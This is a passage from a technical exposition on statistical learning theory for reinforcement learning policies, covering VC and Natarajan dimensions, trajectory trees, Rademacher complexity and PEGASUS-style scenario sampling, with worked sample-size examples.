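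Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, prove the lemma by setting one input aside. Let G(m, d) be the largest possible number of patterns on m inputs for a class of VC dimension at most d. The class produces at most G(m − 1, d) patterns on the first m − 1 inputs. Some of these extend to the last input in only one way, others in both ways, so the total is the number of shorter patterns plus the number that extend in both ways. The patterns that extend in both ways can't shatter d of the first m − 1 inputs, because adding the last input would then give a shattered set of size d + 1. There are therefore at most G(m − 1, d − 1) of them, and

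G(m, d) ≤ G(m − 1, d) + G(m − 1, d − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, which is why the solution is a sum of binomial coefficients.

### A second sample that nobody draws

Picking one policy for each pattern and applying the finite-class bound to those policies fails for two reasons. First, the patterns depend on which levels we drew, so we did not fix the chosen policies in advance. Second, policies with the same pattern have equal sample averages but may have different values. If no training obstacle lies between 2.00 and 2.01, the policies with those thresholds act identically on the sample but may differ on new levels. The true values can therefore take infinitely many values even though, according to the Georgia Tech slides, the sample averages take only finitely many.

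Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by replacing the true value with the average on a second sample of N levels. This "ghost" sample exists only in the proof, which goes as follows for N ≥ 2/ε²:

1. Suppose some policy has a gap of more than ε on the first sample. By Chebyshev's inequality, its average on the second sample lies within ε/2 of its value with probability at least one half. The two averages then differ by at least ε/2. The chance of a large gap is therefore at most twice the chance that some policy's two averages differ by at least ε/2.
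2. The second event depends only on how policies act on the 2N levels, so we need one policy per pattern on those levels.
3. Arrange the 2N levels in N pairs, each with one level from either sample. All the levels come from the same distribution, so we can flip a coin for each pair and swap its members on heads without changing any probability. For a fixed pattern, the difference between the two averages is now an average of N independent terms, each of which is a fixed number between −1 and 1 with a random sign. By Hoeffding's inequality, it reaches ε/2 in size with probability at most 2 exp(−Nε²/8).
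4. The levels and their patterns were fixed before the coin flips, so the union bound over patterns is valid.

Write S(2N) for the largest number of different lists of returns that the class can produce on 2N draws. Then

P( some π in Π has |V̂(π) − V(π)| > ε ) ≤ 4 S(2N) exp(−Nε²/8).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this for binary outcomes and averaged over every reordering of the 2N draws. Swapping pairs gives the same constants and also works for any returns between 0 and 1. The random signs in step 3 reappear in Rademacher complexity, which measures a class on the observed data.

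If S(2N) grows only as a power of N, the exponential shrinks faster than S(2N) grows, and the bound goes to zero. For threshold policies, S(2N) is at most 2N + 1, and ε = δ = 0.05 requires about 51,000 levels, compared with 738 for a single policy. Much of the difference comes from the exponent, which is 16 times smaller than in Hoeffding's inequality for one policy. The Georgia Tech slides give a rule of thumb of more than ten examples per unit of VC dimension, but its derivation ignores the constants, so it isn't a guarantee.

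As Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) recall in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, a class in two-label classification is agnostically learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" here means learnable for every distribution of examples, and a particular distribution may be much easier to learn from.

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) studies policies that take an action when one feature lies below a smooth function of the others. It shows that this class has infinite VC dimension however tightly we limit the function and its derivatives. We can place any number of points side by side just above a flat boundary, then raise the boundary over any of them with a small bump. Each bump puts its point below the boundary, so choosing which bumps to include produces every pattern of actions. If the limits on smoothness require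 lower bumps, we move the points closer to the boundary.

Such carefully placed points are rare if the features have bounded density. Finitely many representative boundaries then approximate all the others, and each policy differs from its representative only on a thin strip. In a one-step task, Hoeffding's inequality limits how much of the sample falls in each strip, so a uniform bound holds even though the VC dimension is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a given distribution, uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of patterns on N draws, divided by N, tends to zero as N grows.

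### Trajectory trees

With more than one step, it is less clear which inputs to count patterns on, because a policy's early actions determine what it observes later. Kearns and colleagues solved this in 1999 with trajectory trees, which record what would happen after every possible sequence of actions. Building one requires a generative model, a simulator that can be asked for the outcome of any action in any state. For two actions and a horizon of H steps, the construction is:

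1. Label the root with the starting state and what the agent observes there.
2. Call the simulator once for each action. Each call returns a random next state, an observation and a reward. The state and observation label a new child node, and the reward labels the link to it.
3. Do the same at every new node until the tree has depth H.

The tree has 2^H − 1 nodes where a policy must choose an action. It has 2^(H+1) − 2 links, each of which requires one simulator call.

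A deterministic policy traces a single path through the tree from the root to a leaf, choosing an action at each node and moving to the corresponding child. Its return on the tree is the sum of the rewards along the path. Each choice can depend only on the history of observations, actions and rewards leading to that node, not on the underlying state. Kearns and colleagues give the example of an elevator simulator that tracks how long every rider has waited, while the controller receives only which call buttons are lit.

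A tree can be used to score any policy, so it meets the requirement that the same draws be reused. For a fixed policy, the returns on different trees are also independent, and their expected value is the policy's value. This is because the order in which a tree's branches are built doesn't affect its distribution, so the policy's own path can be built first, as an ordinary episode.

Each tree therefore counts as one environment draw, so the finite-class bound applies unchanged. A million policies need 3,501 trees at ε = δ = 0.05, whatever the horizon. Kearns and colleagues state a finite-class theorem of the same form, in which on the order of (V_max/ε)² ln(|Π|/δ) trees are enough, where V_max is the largest possible return. Their theorem also covers discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. For these, they cut off the tree at a depth beyond which the remaining rewards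 can add at most ε/2.

Trees save simulator calls only when the horizon is short enough. For a million policies and H = 10, the trees take about 7.2 million calls, while a separate sample for each policy takes about 35 billion. Trees need fewer calls up to a horizon of 23 steps, after which building every branch takes more than testing each policy separately.

### Different returns require different actions

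For an infinite class, we need to know how many different lists of returns the policies can produce on N trees. Suppose two policies earn different returns on some tree. Both start at the root, and as long as they choose the same actions, they visit the same nodes and collect the same rewards. So they must choose different actions at some node on both paths.

It follows that two policies that act alike at every node of all N trees earn the same N returns. The number of lists of returns is therefore at most the number of action patterns on the histories in the trees. There are fewer than N · 2^H histories at which a policy has to choose. If Π has VC dimension d as a class of functions from histories to two actions, Sauer's lemma gives at most

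(eN · 2^H / d)^d

lists of returns. The logarithm of this number is

d ln(eN/d) + dH ln 2,

which grows linearly with H although the size of each tree grows exponentially. This is the infinite-class theorem of Kearns and colleagues. For deterministic policies with two actions, on the order of

(V_max/ε)² (H · VC(Π) + ln(1/δ))

trees are enough for every policy's average return to lie within ε of its value, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states doesn't appear, so the theorem holds even for infinitely many. Their own derivation gives an extra factor of about ln(1/ε) that the statement omits, but chaining removes it.

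The second-sample bound turns the count into numbers. We put 2N trees into the formula and require

Nε²/8 ≥ ln(4/δ) + d ln(2eN/d) + dH ln 2.

For example, a linear policy might take nine numbers as input at each step, such as distances and speeds, and choose between two actions. It has ten parameters, including the offset, so d = 10. The return lies between 0 and 1, and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Horizon H | Trees | Simulator calls per tree | Total simulator calls |
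|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432,000 | 2 | 864,000 |
| 10 | 644,000 | 2,046 | 1.3 billion |
| 20 | 876,000 | 2.1 million | 1.8 trillion |
| 100 | 2.7 million | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |

Going from 10 steps to 100 roughly quadruples the number of trees, the sample size in the theorem, but the number of simulator calls grows exponentially and becomes infeasible. A search that moves from policy to policy needs to build only the branches it visits, which takes H calls per tree for each policy it tries. Whether any method can avoid the exponential number of calls for a whole class depends on how many situations its policies can reach.

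### Pseudo-dimension: returns, values and probabilities

Returns and action probabilities are real numbers, so shattering needs a new definition. A class of real-valued functions pseudo-shatters a set of inputs if we can assign each input a threshold such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class produces that pattern. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class pseudo-shatters.

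Blum and Sharma work out the pseudo-dimension of straight lines, ax + b. With two inputs and thresholds of zero, lines can produce all four above/below patterns. With three inputs, the class would need one line that lies above, below and above the three thresholds, and another that lies below, above and below. The difference between these lines would be a straight line that changes sign twice, which is impossible, so the pseudo-dimension is 2. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a linear space of functions has a pseudo-dimension equal to its ordinary dimension.

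For a class of functions that take only two values, the pseudo-dimension equals the VC dimension. Subtracting a fixed function from every function in the class doesn't change the pseudo-dimension, because we can shift the threshold at each point by the fixed function's value there. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* uses both facts to bound how fast its covering numbers grow.

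Kearns and colleagues use the pseudo-dimension for policies that choose actions at random. They add a random number to each node of the tree, which makes such a policy a deterministic function of the history and that number, so the earlier count applies. The VC dimension of these deterministic functions equals the pseudo-dimension of the original action probabilities, and it replaces VC(Π) in the theorem.

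For softmax policies with 100 weights and two actions, the probability of the first action is an increasing function of a weighted sum of 100 numbers. Applying an increasing function to both the sums and their thresholds preserves which sums exceed their thresholds, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 100. For H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the tree bound then requires about 26.7 million trees, compared with 324,000 draws for the better cover. Unlike the cover, though, the tree bound requires no limit on the length of the weight vector, so it also holds for arbitrarily steep softmax policies and the deterministic ones they approach.

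In their proof, Kearns and colleagues treat each policy as a function that assigns a return to every tree, and show that these functions have a pseudo-dimension of order H · VC(Π). A general theorem for real-valued functions then gives the uniform bound. This route can require many more trees than counting the lists of returns directly. In the example with d = 10 and H = 10, the pseudo-dimension is at most 153. Li's version of the theorem, which has explicit constants, then requires about 54 million trees, compared with 644,000 for direct counting.

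Behaviours can be counted directly when policies are deterministic because such a policy has only finitely many possible paths through a given set of trees. Learned value functions, which predict the return from each state, can output a continuum of numbers even on a fixed set of inputs, so measuring their complexity requires the pseudo-dimension. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) studies an algorithm that learns both a policy and a value function. It assumes that the value functions have finite pseudo-dimension and, because there may be more than two actions, that the policies have finite Natarajan dimension.

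### Natarajan dimension: more than two actions

*On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) studied how to learn functions as well as sets, and the Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two actions. A policy class shatters a set of inputs in this sense if we can assign each input a pair of different actions, which may vary between inputs, so that for every way of choosing one action from each pair, some policy in the class makes those choices. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest shattered set, and with only two actions it equals the VC dimension.

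Suppose a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of p features of the state and the action, and takes the action with the highest score. Its choice between two given actions depends on the sign of the difference between their scores, which is a weighted sum of the differences between their features, with the same p weights. Ties aside, shattering n inputs therefore requires producing every pattern of signs on n vectors in p dimensions, which is impossible when n is greater than p. So the Natarajan dimension is at most p, however many actions there are. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) notes that finite bounds also exist for decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

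Sauer's lemma has a counterpart for A actions. A class of Natarajan dimension d has at most

(em(A + 1)² / (2d))^d

patterns on m inputs. Li uses it to extend the trajectory-tree argument to infinite classes with any finite number of actions. In a full tree, each node now has A children, so there are at most A^H histories per tree at which the policy has to choose. The logarithm of the count still grows linearly with H. With ten weights, ten steps and four actions instead of two, the bound rises from 644,000 trees to about 960,000. Each tree now takes about 1.4 million simulator calls instead of 2,046, so the total rises from 1.3 billion to 1.3 trillion.

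Kearns and colleagues encode each action in bits, so they don't need to define a new dimension for problems with more than two actions. A choice among eight actions becomes three successive choices between two, with no reward or new observation until the third. This triples the horizon, and the two-action theorem applies to the recoded policies.

A finite Natarajan dimension is enough for a uniform bound only if the number of actions is limited. Suppose every finite list of levels has its own policy, which takes a private action, used by no other policy, on the listed levels and a default action on all others. A private action identifies the policy that took it, so the class can't produce all four combinations of two actions per level on any pair of levels, and its Natarajan dimension is 1. But if the default action always earns 1, private actions earn 0 and no level comes up twice, the policy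 whose list matches the training sample has a sample average of 0 and a value of 1, so the uniform bound fails at every sample size.

*Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the number of labels is unlimited, a different quantity, the graph dimension, determines whether uniform convergence holds. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which policies can match one fixed list of actions on any chosen subset and differ from it on the rest. The private-action policies can do this for sets of any size, with the default action as the fixed action for every input, so their graph dimension is infinite.

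Some classes with infinite graph dimension are still learnable by other methods. Cohen and colleagues show that the number of examples required then depends on two terms. The first, the Natarajan dimension divided by ε², dominates when the permitted error ε is small. The second is proportional to 1/ε and grows with the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which determines whether the class is learnable. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) shows that the best possible second term is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. These results concern one-step classification. Cohen and colleagues prove theirs by first narrowing each input's possible labels to a short list, without relying on uniform convergence over the original class.

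## Rademacher complexity: measuring a class on the data at hand

Rademacher complexity measures how well the policies in a class can match random noise on the training levels. It therefore depends on the sample, whereas the VC dimension and related measures depend on the hardest set of inputs that could occur and are the same for easy and hard samples.

### Matching random signs

For each of the N training levels, toss a fair coin and write down σᵢ = +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Then look for the policy that best matches these signs, with high returns on the plus levels and low returns on the minus levels. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the score of the best match, averaged over all 2^N sequences of signs:

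R̂ad_N(Π) = E_σ [ max over π in Π of (σ₁R(π, z₁) + … + σ_N R(π, z_N)) / N ].

The expected Rademacher complexity, Rad_N(Π), is the average of this number over all samples of N levels.

The threshold policies from the jumping task are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose there are three levels, each with one obstacle at a different distance, and that jumping gets the coin and waiting doesn't. A threshold policy jumps only in the levels with the nearest obstacles, so the class produces four lists of returns, ordered from the nearest obstacle to the farthest: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

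| Signs, nearest obstacle first | A best policy jumps on | Signed total |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | all three | 3 |
| + + − | the nearest two | 2 |
| + − + | the nearest one | 1 |
| + − − | the nearest one | 1 |
| − + + | all three | 1 |
| − + − | none | 0 |
| − − + | none | 0 |
| − − − | none | 0 |

The totals average 1, and dividing by the three levels gives a complexity of 1/3. A single policy has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. If a class produces all eight lists, one of them always has a 1 at every plus and a 0 at every minus, so the complexity is 1/2. The class of memorising policies has complexity 1/2 at every sample size. For thresholds, the best total is the highest point of a random walk of N steps, which averages at most √(2N/π). Their complexity is therefore at most 0.8/√N, although the class is infinite.

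The course chapter *Rademacher complexity* lists the rule that adding all weighted averages of a finite class's members to the class leaves its complexity unchanged. The class of policies that toss a biased coin to choose between policies A and B therefore has the same complexity as the class containing only A and B.

### From random signs to a uniform bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

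|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2 Rad_N(Π) + √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

Let G be the largest value of V(π) − V̂(π) over the class. The proof first shows that G stays close to its average, then bounds that average.

Replacing one training level changes every sample average by at most 1/N, so it changes G by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function of independent draws with this property. It gives

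P( G ≥ E[G] + t ) ≤ exp(−2Nt²).

The size of the class doesn't appear here, because the inequality concerns the single number G.

The second part, symmetrization, reuses the ghost sample and random swaps from the proof of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Replacing V(π) with the average return on the ghost sample can only raise the expected maximum, because the maximising policy may now also depend on that sample. The swaps then give each difference R(π, zᵢ′) − R(π, zᵢ) a random sign. If we maximise over policies separately for each sample, each maximum has expected value Rad_N(Π), so E[G] ≤ 2 Rad_N(Π).

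The same argument covers policies that look worse than they are, and each direction gets half of δ.

For threshold policies with ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 3,500 levels, compared with 51,000 for the bound based on counting patterns. For the memorising policies, the first term is 1 at every N, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

Replacing one level also changes the empirical complexity by at most 1/N. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives a bound that depends only on the observed sample:

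|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2 R̂ad_N(Π) + 3 √( ln(3/δ) / (2N) ).

In a simulator, an experimenter could estimate the complexity by reversing the reward on the levels assigned a minus sign and training an agent on all the levels. But if training doesn't find the policy that best matches the signs, the estimate is too low, so it can't guarantee a generalization bound.

*Structural Return Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Joseph, Velez and Roy, 2018) uses an estimated complexity to choose among nested policy classes, starting with a small class and moving to larger ones as data accumulate. On three simulated tasks, including balancing a pendulum, this did better with little data than always searching the largest class. But the derivation bounds the estimated complexity only from below, and a guarantee needs an upper bound, so the complexity penalty is closer to a heuristic.

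### Finite classes, covers and Dudley's integral

Massart's lemma connects this measure to counting. If a class produces at most M different lists of returns on the sample, and the mean squared return on the sample is at most c² for each, then

R̂ad_N(Π) ≤ c √( 2 ln M / N ).

The proof resembles that of Hoeffding's inequality. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest signed average is at most the sum of the M separate exponentials, each with expected value at most exp(t²c²/(2N)). Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the complexity by (ln M)/t + tc²/(2N), and choosing t to minimize this bound gives the lemma.

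Subtracting 1/2 from every return leaves the complexity unchanged, so c = 1/2 is enough for returns between 0 and 1. For a million policies at ε = δ = 0.05, the bound then requires about 17,500 levels, while the union bound requires 3,501. Both numbers grow with ln|Π|/ε², but using random signs makes the first about five times larger here.

For the N + 1 lists that threshold policies produce, Massart's lemma gives √(ln(N + 1)/(2N)), while the direct calculation gave 0.8/√N. The lemma's bound has an extra logarithm because it does not use the fact that neighbouring lists differ on only one level.

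Dudley's integral uses these similarities. Measure the distance between two policies by the root mean square difference between their returns on the sample, and let 𝒩(r) be the covering number for this distance. Start from a coarse representative of a policy, move to a finer one, and continue until the remaining difference vanishes. At radius r, each move changes the returns by about r, so Massart's lemma applies with c proportional to r. Adding up the moves gives

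R̂ad_N(Π) ≤ (12/√N) ∫₀¹ √(ln 𝒩(r)) dr.

About 1/r² representatives cover the threshold policies regardless of the sample size, so the integral is about 1.25 and the bound is 15/√N. This bound has no logarithmic factor, but its constant is nearly 20 times that of the direct calculation. For a one-step class of VC dimension d, the same method gives a bound of a constant times √(d/N).

Chaining makes the bound shrink at a faster rate, but its large constant can still make it much worse than a single cover at realistic sample sizes. For the softmax policies with 100 weights and a horizon of 100, Dudley's integral requires about 208 million draws, while the better single cover requires 324,000.

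### Limiting the weights instead of counting them

Consider linear functions w · x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input x has length at most X. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of the signed sum of the inputs. The complexity is therefore B/N times the expected length of σ₁x₁ + … + σ_N x_N. When we square this length and average over the signs, the cross terms cancel and leave at most NX². Hence

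R̂ad_N ≤ BX/√N.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar bound for kernel classes, which consist of linear functions of possibly infinitely many features. Their bound depends on the norm of the functions and on the eigenvalues of the kernel, which describe how the data spread across the features.

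We use the contraction rule to get from scores to policies. Applying an L-Lipschitz function to every output multiplies the complexity by at most L. Our example is the linear softmax policies with B = 10 and features of length at most 1, but with two actions and a single decision per draw. The probability of the first action is a function of the difference between the two scores, with slope at most 1/4. The difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2, so the complexity of the probabilities is at most (1/4)(10)(2)/√N = 5/√N. The same bound holds for the expected return, because it changes no faster than the probability.

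At ε = δ = 0.05, the norm-based bound requires about 51,600 draws, whether there are 100 weights or a million. The better cover required 226,000 draws for 100 weights. But the norm-based bound is much more sensitive to how steep the policies are. Raising B to 10,000 increases its requirement to about 40 billion draws, whereas the cover depends on B only through a logarithm.

### One decision per draw: learning from logged decisions

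The contraction rule also works when the data contain outcomes only for the actions taken. Suppose a hospital has N independent records, each with a patient's features, the treatment given and the outcome, scored between 0 and 1. To estimate a new policy's value, we multiply each outcome by an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the hospital's old policy. If the old policy gave every treatment a probability of at least 1/α, no weight exceeds α.

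Each weighted outcome is then a linear function of the new policy's probability, with a slope of at most α. Both the complexity term and the McDiarmid term grow by a factor of at most α, so the required sample grows by a factor of at most α². If a fair coin chose between two treatments, α is 2 and the previous example requires about 206,000 records.

Kallus (2017), in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning*, points out that these weights waste data, because a deterministic policy gives weight zero to every record in which the patient received a different treatment. Kallus instead chooses weights that minimise the worst error over a space of possible outcome functions, which makes the weighted records resemble the patients and treatments of the new policy. In a simulation with five treatments and 100 records, the usual weights used about 14 records and Kallus's used about 91. The typical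 error of the estimate was 2.21 with exact importance weights, 0.43 with the best of the other standard estimators, and 0.28 with Kallus's weights.

Kallus proves that, for all policies in the class at once, the estimation error is at most a constant times Rad_N(Π) plus a constant times 1/√N. Here Rad_N(Π) is the complexity of the policies' action probabilities, summed over the treatments, so nobody has to analyse the returns separately. The learned policy's shortfall from the best in the class has the same order, which is 1/√N for linear policies with bounded weights. The theorem assumes that:

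- the records are independent;
- given the recorded features, the choice of treatment does not depend on the potential outcomes;
- the old policy gave every treatment a probability of at least 1/α;
- the noise in the outcomes is bounded;
- the expected outcomes belong to the chosen function space.

If the last assumption fails, a sufficiently flexible function space still makes the error vanish as N grows, but the theorem gives no rate.

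### Why contraction fails after the first decision

In the hospital example, the patient's features are part of the draw, so every policy receives the same N inputs. The return depends on the policy only through its outputs on those inputs, and the contraction rule requires both conditions.

The input to a policy's second decision depends on its first action, so there is no common list of inputs on which to measure the policy class. A trajectory tree provides a common list, but its length grows exponentially with the horizon. The return also depends jointly on the policy's actions across the tree, since an early action determines which later ones matter.

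Some analyses assume that small changes in states and actions have small effects. Wang and colleagues require the next state to be a Lipschitz function of the current state and action, and Joseph and colleagues also require this of the rewards and the policy. The effects still accumulate over time. In the analysis by Joseph and colleagues, if each step can multiply a difference by 1.1 and 100 steps remain, a small difference can change the return by up to about 138,000 times its immediate effect on the reward. If each step instead multiplies differences by 0.9, the return changes by at most 10 times the immediate effect.

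*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a constant for changes in the policy's parameters, and this constant grows in the same way. It then bounds the Rademacher complexity for a limited number of bounded parameters. When differences grow at each step, such a bound is finite but soon becomes too large to be useful. A game in which one late jump is fatal doesn't satisfy the assumption.

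### Sequential problems with fixed inputs

Learning one step at a time from a fixed set of states avoids this difficulty. Duan and colleagues study batch value learning, where the data are recorded states, actions, rewards and next states, with n records for each step of the episode. The learner fits functions that predict the future reward of each action. The Bellman error is the mean squared difference between a prediction and its target. The target is the reward plus the best predicted value at the next state, averaged over possible next states. All candidate functions are evaluated on the same recorded inputs, so ordinary Rademacher complexity applies.

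If every record contains two independent next states, minimising an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error comes close to the best function in the class. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the excess error is at most a constant times

(sum of the Rademacher complexities over all steps) + H² √( ln(1/δ) / n ).

This holds for any environment and any distribution of records. The learner needs the second next state because with only one, the squared error also includes the randomness of the transition, which the learner can wrongly count as prediction error.

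Duan and colleagues prove that when each record has only a single next state, no algorithm can give a comparable guarantee without further assumptions. Their counterexample has one action, S states and only two candidate functions. The excess error can still be of order √S/n, although the finite-class bound would suggest that two candidates are easy to tell apart. A common remedy is to assume completeness, which means that for every candidate at one step, the class for the previous step contains a good approximation of the reward plus that candidate's best predicted next value. This assumption is demanding because adding one function at a late step can require new functions at every earlier step.

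Under completeness, fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that fits the steps from last to first, has an excess Bellman error bound of order 1/√n for typical classes with finitely many parameters. Local Rademacher complexity improves this bound to order 1/n. It measures only the functions close to the best one, since the sample soon rules out the clearly worse ones. For linear functions with d features, those within mean squared distance r of the best have a complexity of about √(dr/n). This equals r when r = d/n, and this value replaces the complexity of the whole class in the bound.

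The improvement matters because the policy's loss in value is at most 2H√(C × Bellman error), where C limits how much more often any policy can visit a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data. A Bellman error of order 1/√n guarantees a value loss of at most order n^(−1/4), so halving this guarantee takes 16 times as much data. With the local bound, it takes four times as much. These results apply to the function the algorithm learns and do not bound the generalization gap of every policy.

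*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) applies the local method to policies. Its algorithm repeatedly draws n states from a fixed distribution, estimates the value of each action under the current policy, and selects the policy in Π that best agrees with the better actions. Each round is therefore a one-step classification problem in which each mistake is weighted by the difference in value between the two actions.

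For a class of VC dimension d, the part of the error due to the finite sample is of order d ln(n)/n, compared with √(d/n) in earlier work. The analysis assumes two actions, fresh states in each round, and value estimates that are independent of those states. Errors in the value estimates increase the bound, but by less if the two actions rarely have nearly equal values. The faster rate also has a drawback in agnostic learning, because the bound includes 12 times the loss of the best policy in the class. If that policy has a loss of 0.01, the bound never falls below 0.12. The factor of 12 can be reduced towards 1, but only if the other constants grow.

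Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, bound how much the value an agent loses through suboptimal actions differs between training and deployment. For an unchanged environment and T training episodes, the bound contains twice the summed empirical complexities of a class of value functions and a term of order H²√(ln(H/δ)/T). It also contains L·H·√(2 ln A), where L measures how strongly the distribution of states responds to the policy. More episodes do not shrink this last term, which can remain when the training policy changes. The proof assumes independent episodes, and without that assumption the analysis needs a sequential version of Rademacher complexity.

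### Counting outcomes in branch-and-cut

*Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (Cheng and Basu, 2025) avoids contraction by counting the outcomes of whole episodes. Branch-and-cut is the main method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It splits a problem into a tree of subproblems and adds constraints, called cuts, that rule out fractional solutions. At each step, a policy scores the available choices and takes the highest-scoring one. One possible measure of its performance is the final size of the tree, with smaller trees being better.

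For a fixed problem, a small change in the weights has no effect unless it changes the order of two scores. The points where this happens divide the space of weights into regions. Within a region, the policy makes the same decisions on every training problem, so its costs are constant. The number of regions therefore bounds the number of different lists of costs, even though the policies have real-valued weights and make many decisions in sequence.

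Cheng and Basu derive two bounds from this count. Both assume independent problems, bounded costs, a limited number of choices per step, deterministic transitions, and scores that are piecewise polynomial in the weights. Linear scores and neural networks with ReLU activations satisfy the last condition. Both errors fall roughly as 1/√N, but they depend differently on the length of the search. For ReLU networks:

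- The pseudo-dimension bound contains the number of rounds M times the logarithm of the number of choices.
- The Rademacher bound, which uses Massart's lemma, contains only the logarithm of the total number of state-action pairs that can arise on the training problems.

In the worst case, the number of pairs grows exponentially with M, and the Rademacher bound has no advantage. Cheng and Basu give an example in which it does have an advantage. Only the choice of branching variable is learned, and every branch immediately leads to a subproblem without a solution, so a problem with n variables produces only on the order of n pairs. Before constants, the leading factors in the required sample sizes are M ln n and the logarithm of the total number of pairs. For 100 variables, 1,000 rounds and 10,000 training problems, these are about 4,600 and 14, respectively.

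The count must include every pair that some policy in the class could reach, so watching one policy run is not enough to calculate it. Cheng and Basu note that the pseudo-dimension bound also improves if the number of reachable pairs is known to be small for every problem, so the saving does not come from random signs alone.

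## When simple policies have complicated returns

A uniform bound on the generalization gap needs the class of returns to be simple, and a simple policy class does not guarantee this. Suppose a program g computes the next state from the current state, the action and a random input ξ. Under a policy π, the state then evolves as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, π(s_t), ξ_t).

The return is the sum of rewards along this sequence. Each action helps determine the input to the next decision, so the return depends on up to H nested applications of the policy, interleaved with the dynamics. The VC dimension or pseudo-dimension of Π measures the complexity of only a single application. Whether it also limits the complexity of the returns depends on the number of actions and on g.

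### Random numbers drawn once

Ng and Jordan's PEGASUS, first published in 2000, uses a deterministic simulator. An ordinary generative model draws its random numbers internally, so the same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes. A deterministic simulator takes the random numbers as an input. This is a stronger requirement, but most simulators are programs that call a random number generator, and a programmer can usually expose those calls. The method has four steps:

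1. Draw N scenarios. Each consists of a starting state and H random inputs, one for each time step.
2. Run a policy on every scenario, feeding the simulator the stored input for each step.
3. Average the returns to get V̂(π).
4. Search for a policy with a high V̂(π), using the same N scenarios throughout.

After the first step, V̂ is a deterministic function of the policy's parameters, so any standard optimisation method can search for its maximum. If the dynamics, rewards and policy are smooth, the chain rule gives its gradient.

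Two policies that choose different actions at the third step usually visit different states from then on. This is not a problem here, because the scenarios come from a distribution that does not depend on the policy. According to Wang and colleagues, the distribution of examples in supervised learning stays fixed while the loss changes with the predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays fixed while the distribution of episodes changes with the policy. If we treat the scenario as the example and the whole simulated episode as part of the scoring rule, the problem has the supervised form again. The same stored random number may determine a gust of wind under one policy and the bounce of a ball under another, but for each policy separately, it is still independent of everything that happened before.

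Some real tasks have this form without a simulator. In an inventory problem, for example, customer demand may not depend on how much the shop orders, so the owner can replay last year's demand under any ordering rule. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies such problems and uses the fact that the external inputs determine a policy's states and actions. Where nobody can record or replay the inputs, evaluating a new policy requires other methods.

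### Two actions, then infinitely many

Ng and Jordan's first theorem covers deterministic policies that choose between two actions. If Π has VC dimension d, a number of scenarios polynomial in d, the horizon and 1/ε is enough to bring every policy's average return within ε of its value. The number of states does not matter, and the simulator can be arbitrarily irregular.

The count of action patterns on trajectory trees also applies to scenarios, because a scenario determines what would happen after every action sequence, even though we never compute all the branches. The required number of scenarios therefore grows only linearly with H. For d = 10, H = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, we need 2.7 million scenarios, the same as the number of trees earlier. They contain 270 million random inputs to store. Running one policy on all of them takes 270 million simulator steps, whereas building the trees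 would have taken 6.8 × 10³⁶.

With infinitely many actions, the uniform bound can fail even for constant policies. In Ng and Jordan's counterexample, the agent makes one decision and then receives a reward of 1 or −1. The simulator draws one random number between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many sets that consist of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and have a total length of exactly 1/2, but we can number them. Action k earns 1 if the random number lies in the kth set and −1 otherwise. Policy k always takes action k.

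Every set has length 1/2, so every policy has a value of 0. But for any N random numbers, we can enclose each one in a tiny interval and add more intervals until the total length is 1/2. This gives one of the listed sets, so its policy scores 1 on the whole sample. The gap between the sample score and the value is therefore 1 at every sample size, even though the policies are very simple and ignore the state.

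In this task, the action has no effect on the reward probabilities. Another program could simulate the same task by giving a reward of 1 whenever the random number is below 1/2, whatever the action. All policies would then have the same return on each scenario, and a sample large enough for one policy would be large enough for all. The size of the gap therefore depends on the task, the policies, and how the program turns random numbers into outcomes.

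### Smoothness as a third condition

Ng and Jordan's theorem for continuous actions rules out such simulators. It considers the one-step dynamics of each policy, which map the current state and random input directly to the next state. States, actions and random inputs are vectors of bounded numbers. The theorem assumes that:

- each coordinate of the next state, as a class of functions over all policies in Π, has pseudo-dimension at most d;
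- the one-step dynamics are Lipschitz with constant at most B;
- the reward is a Lipschitz function of the state.

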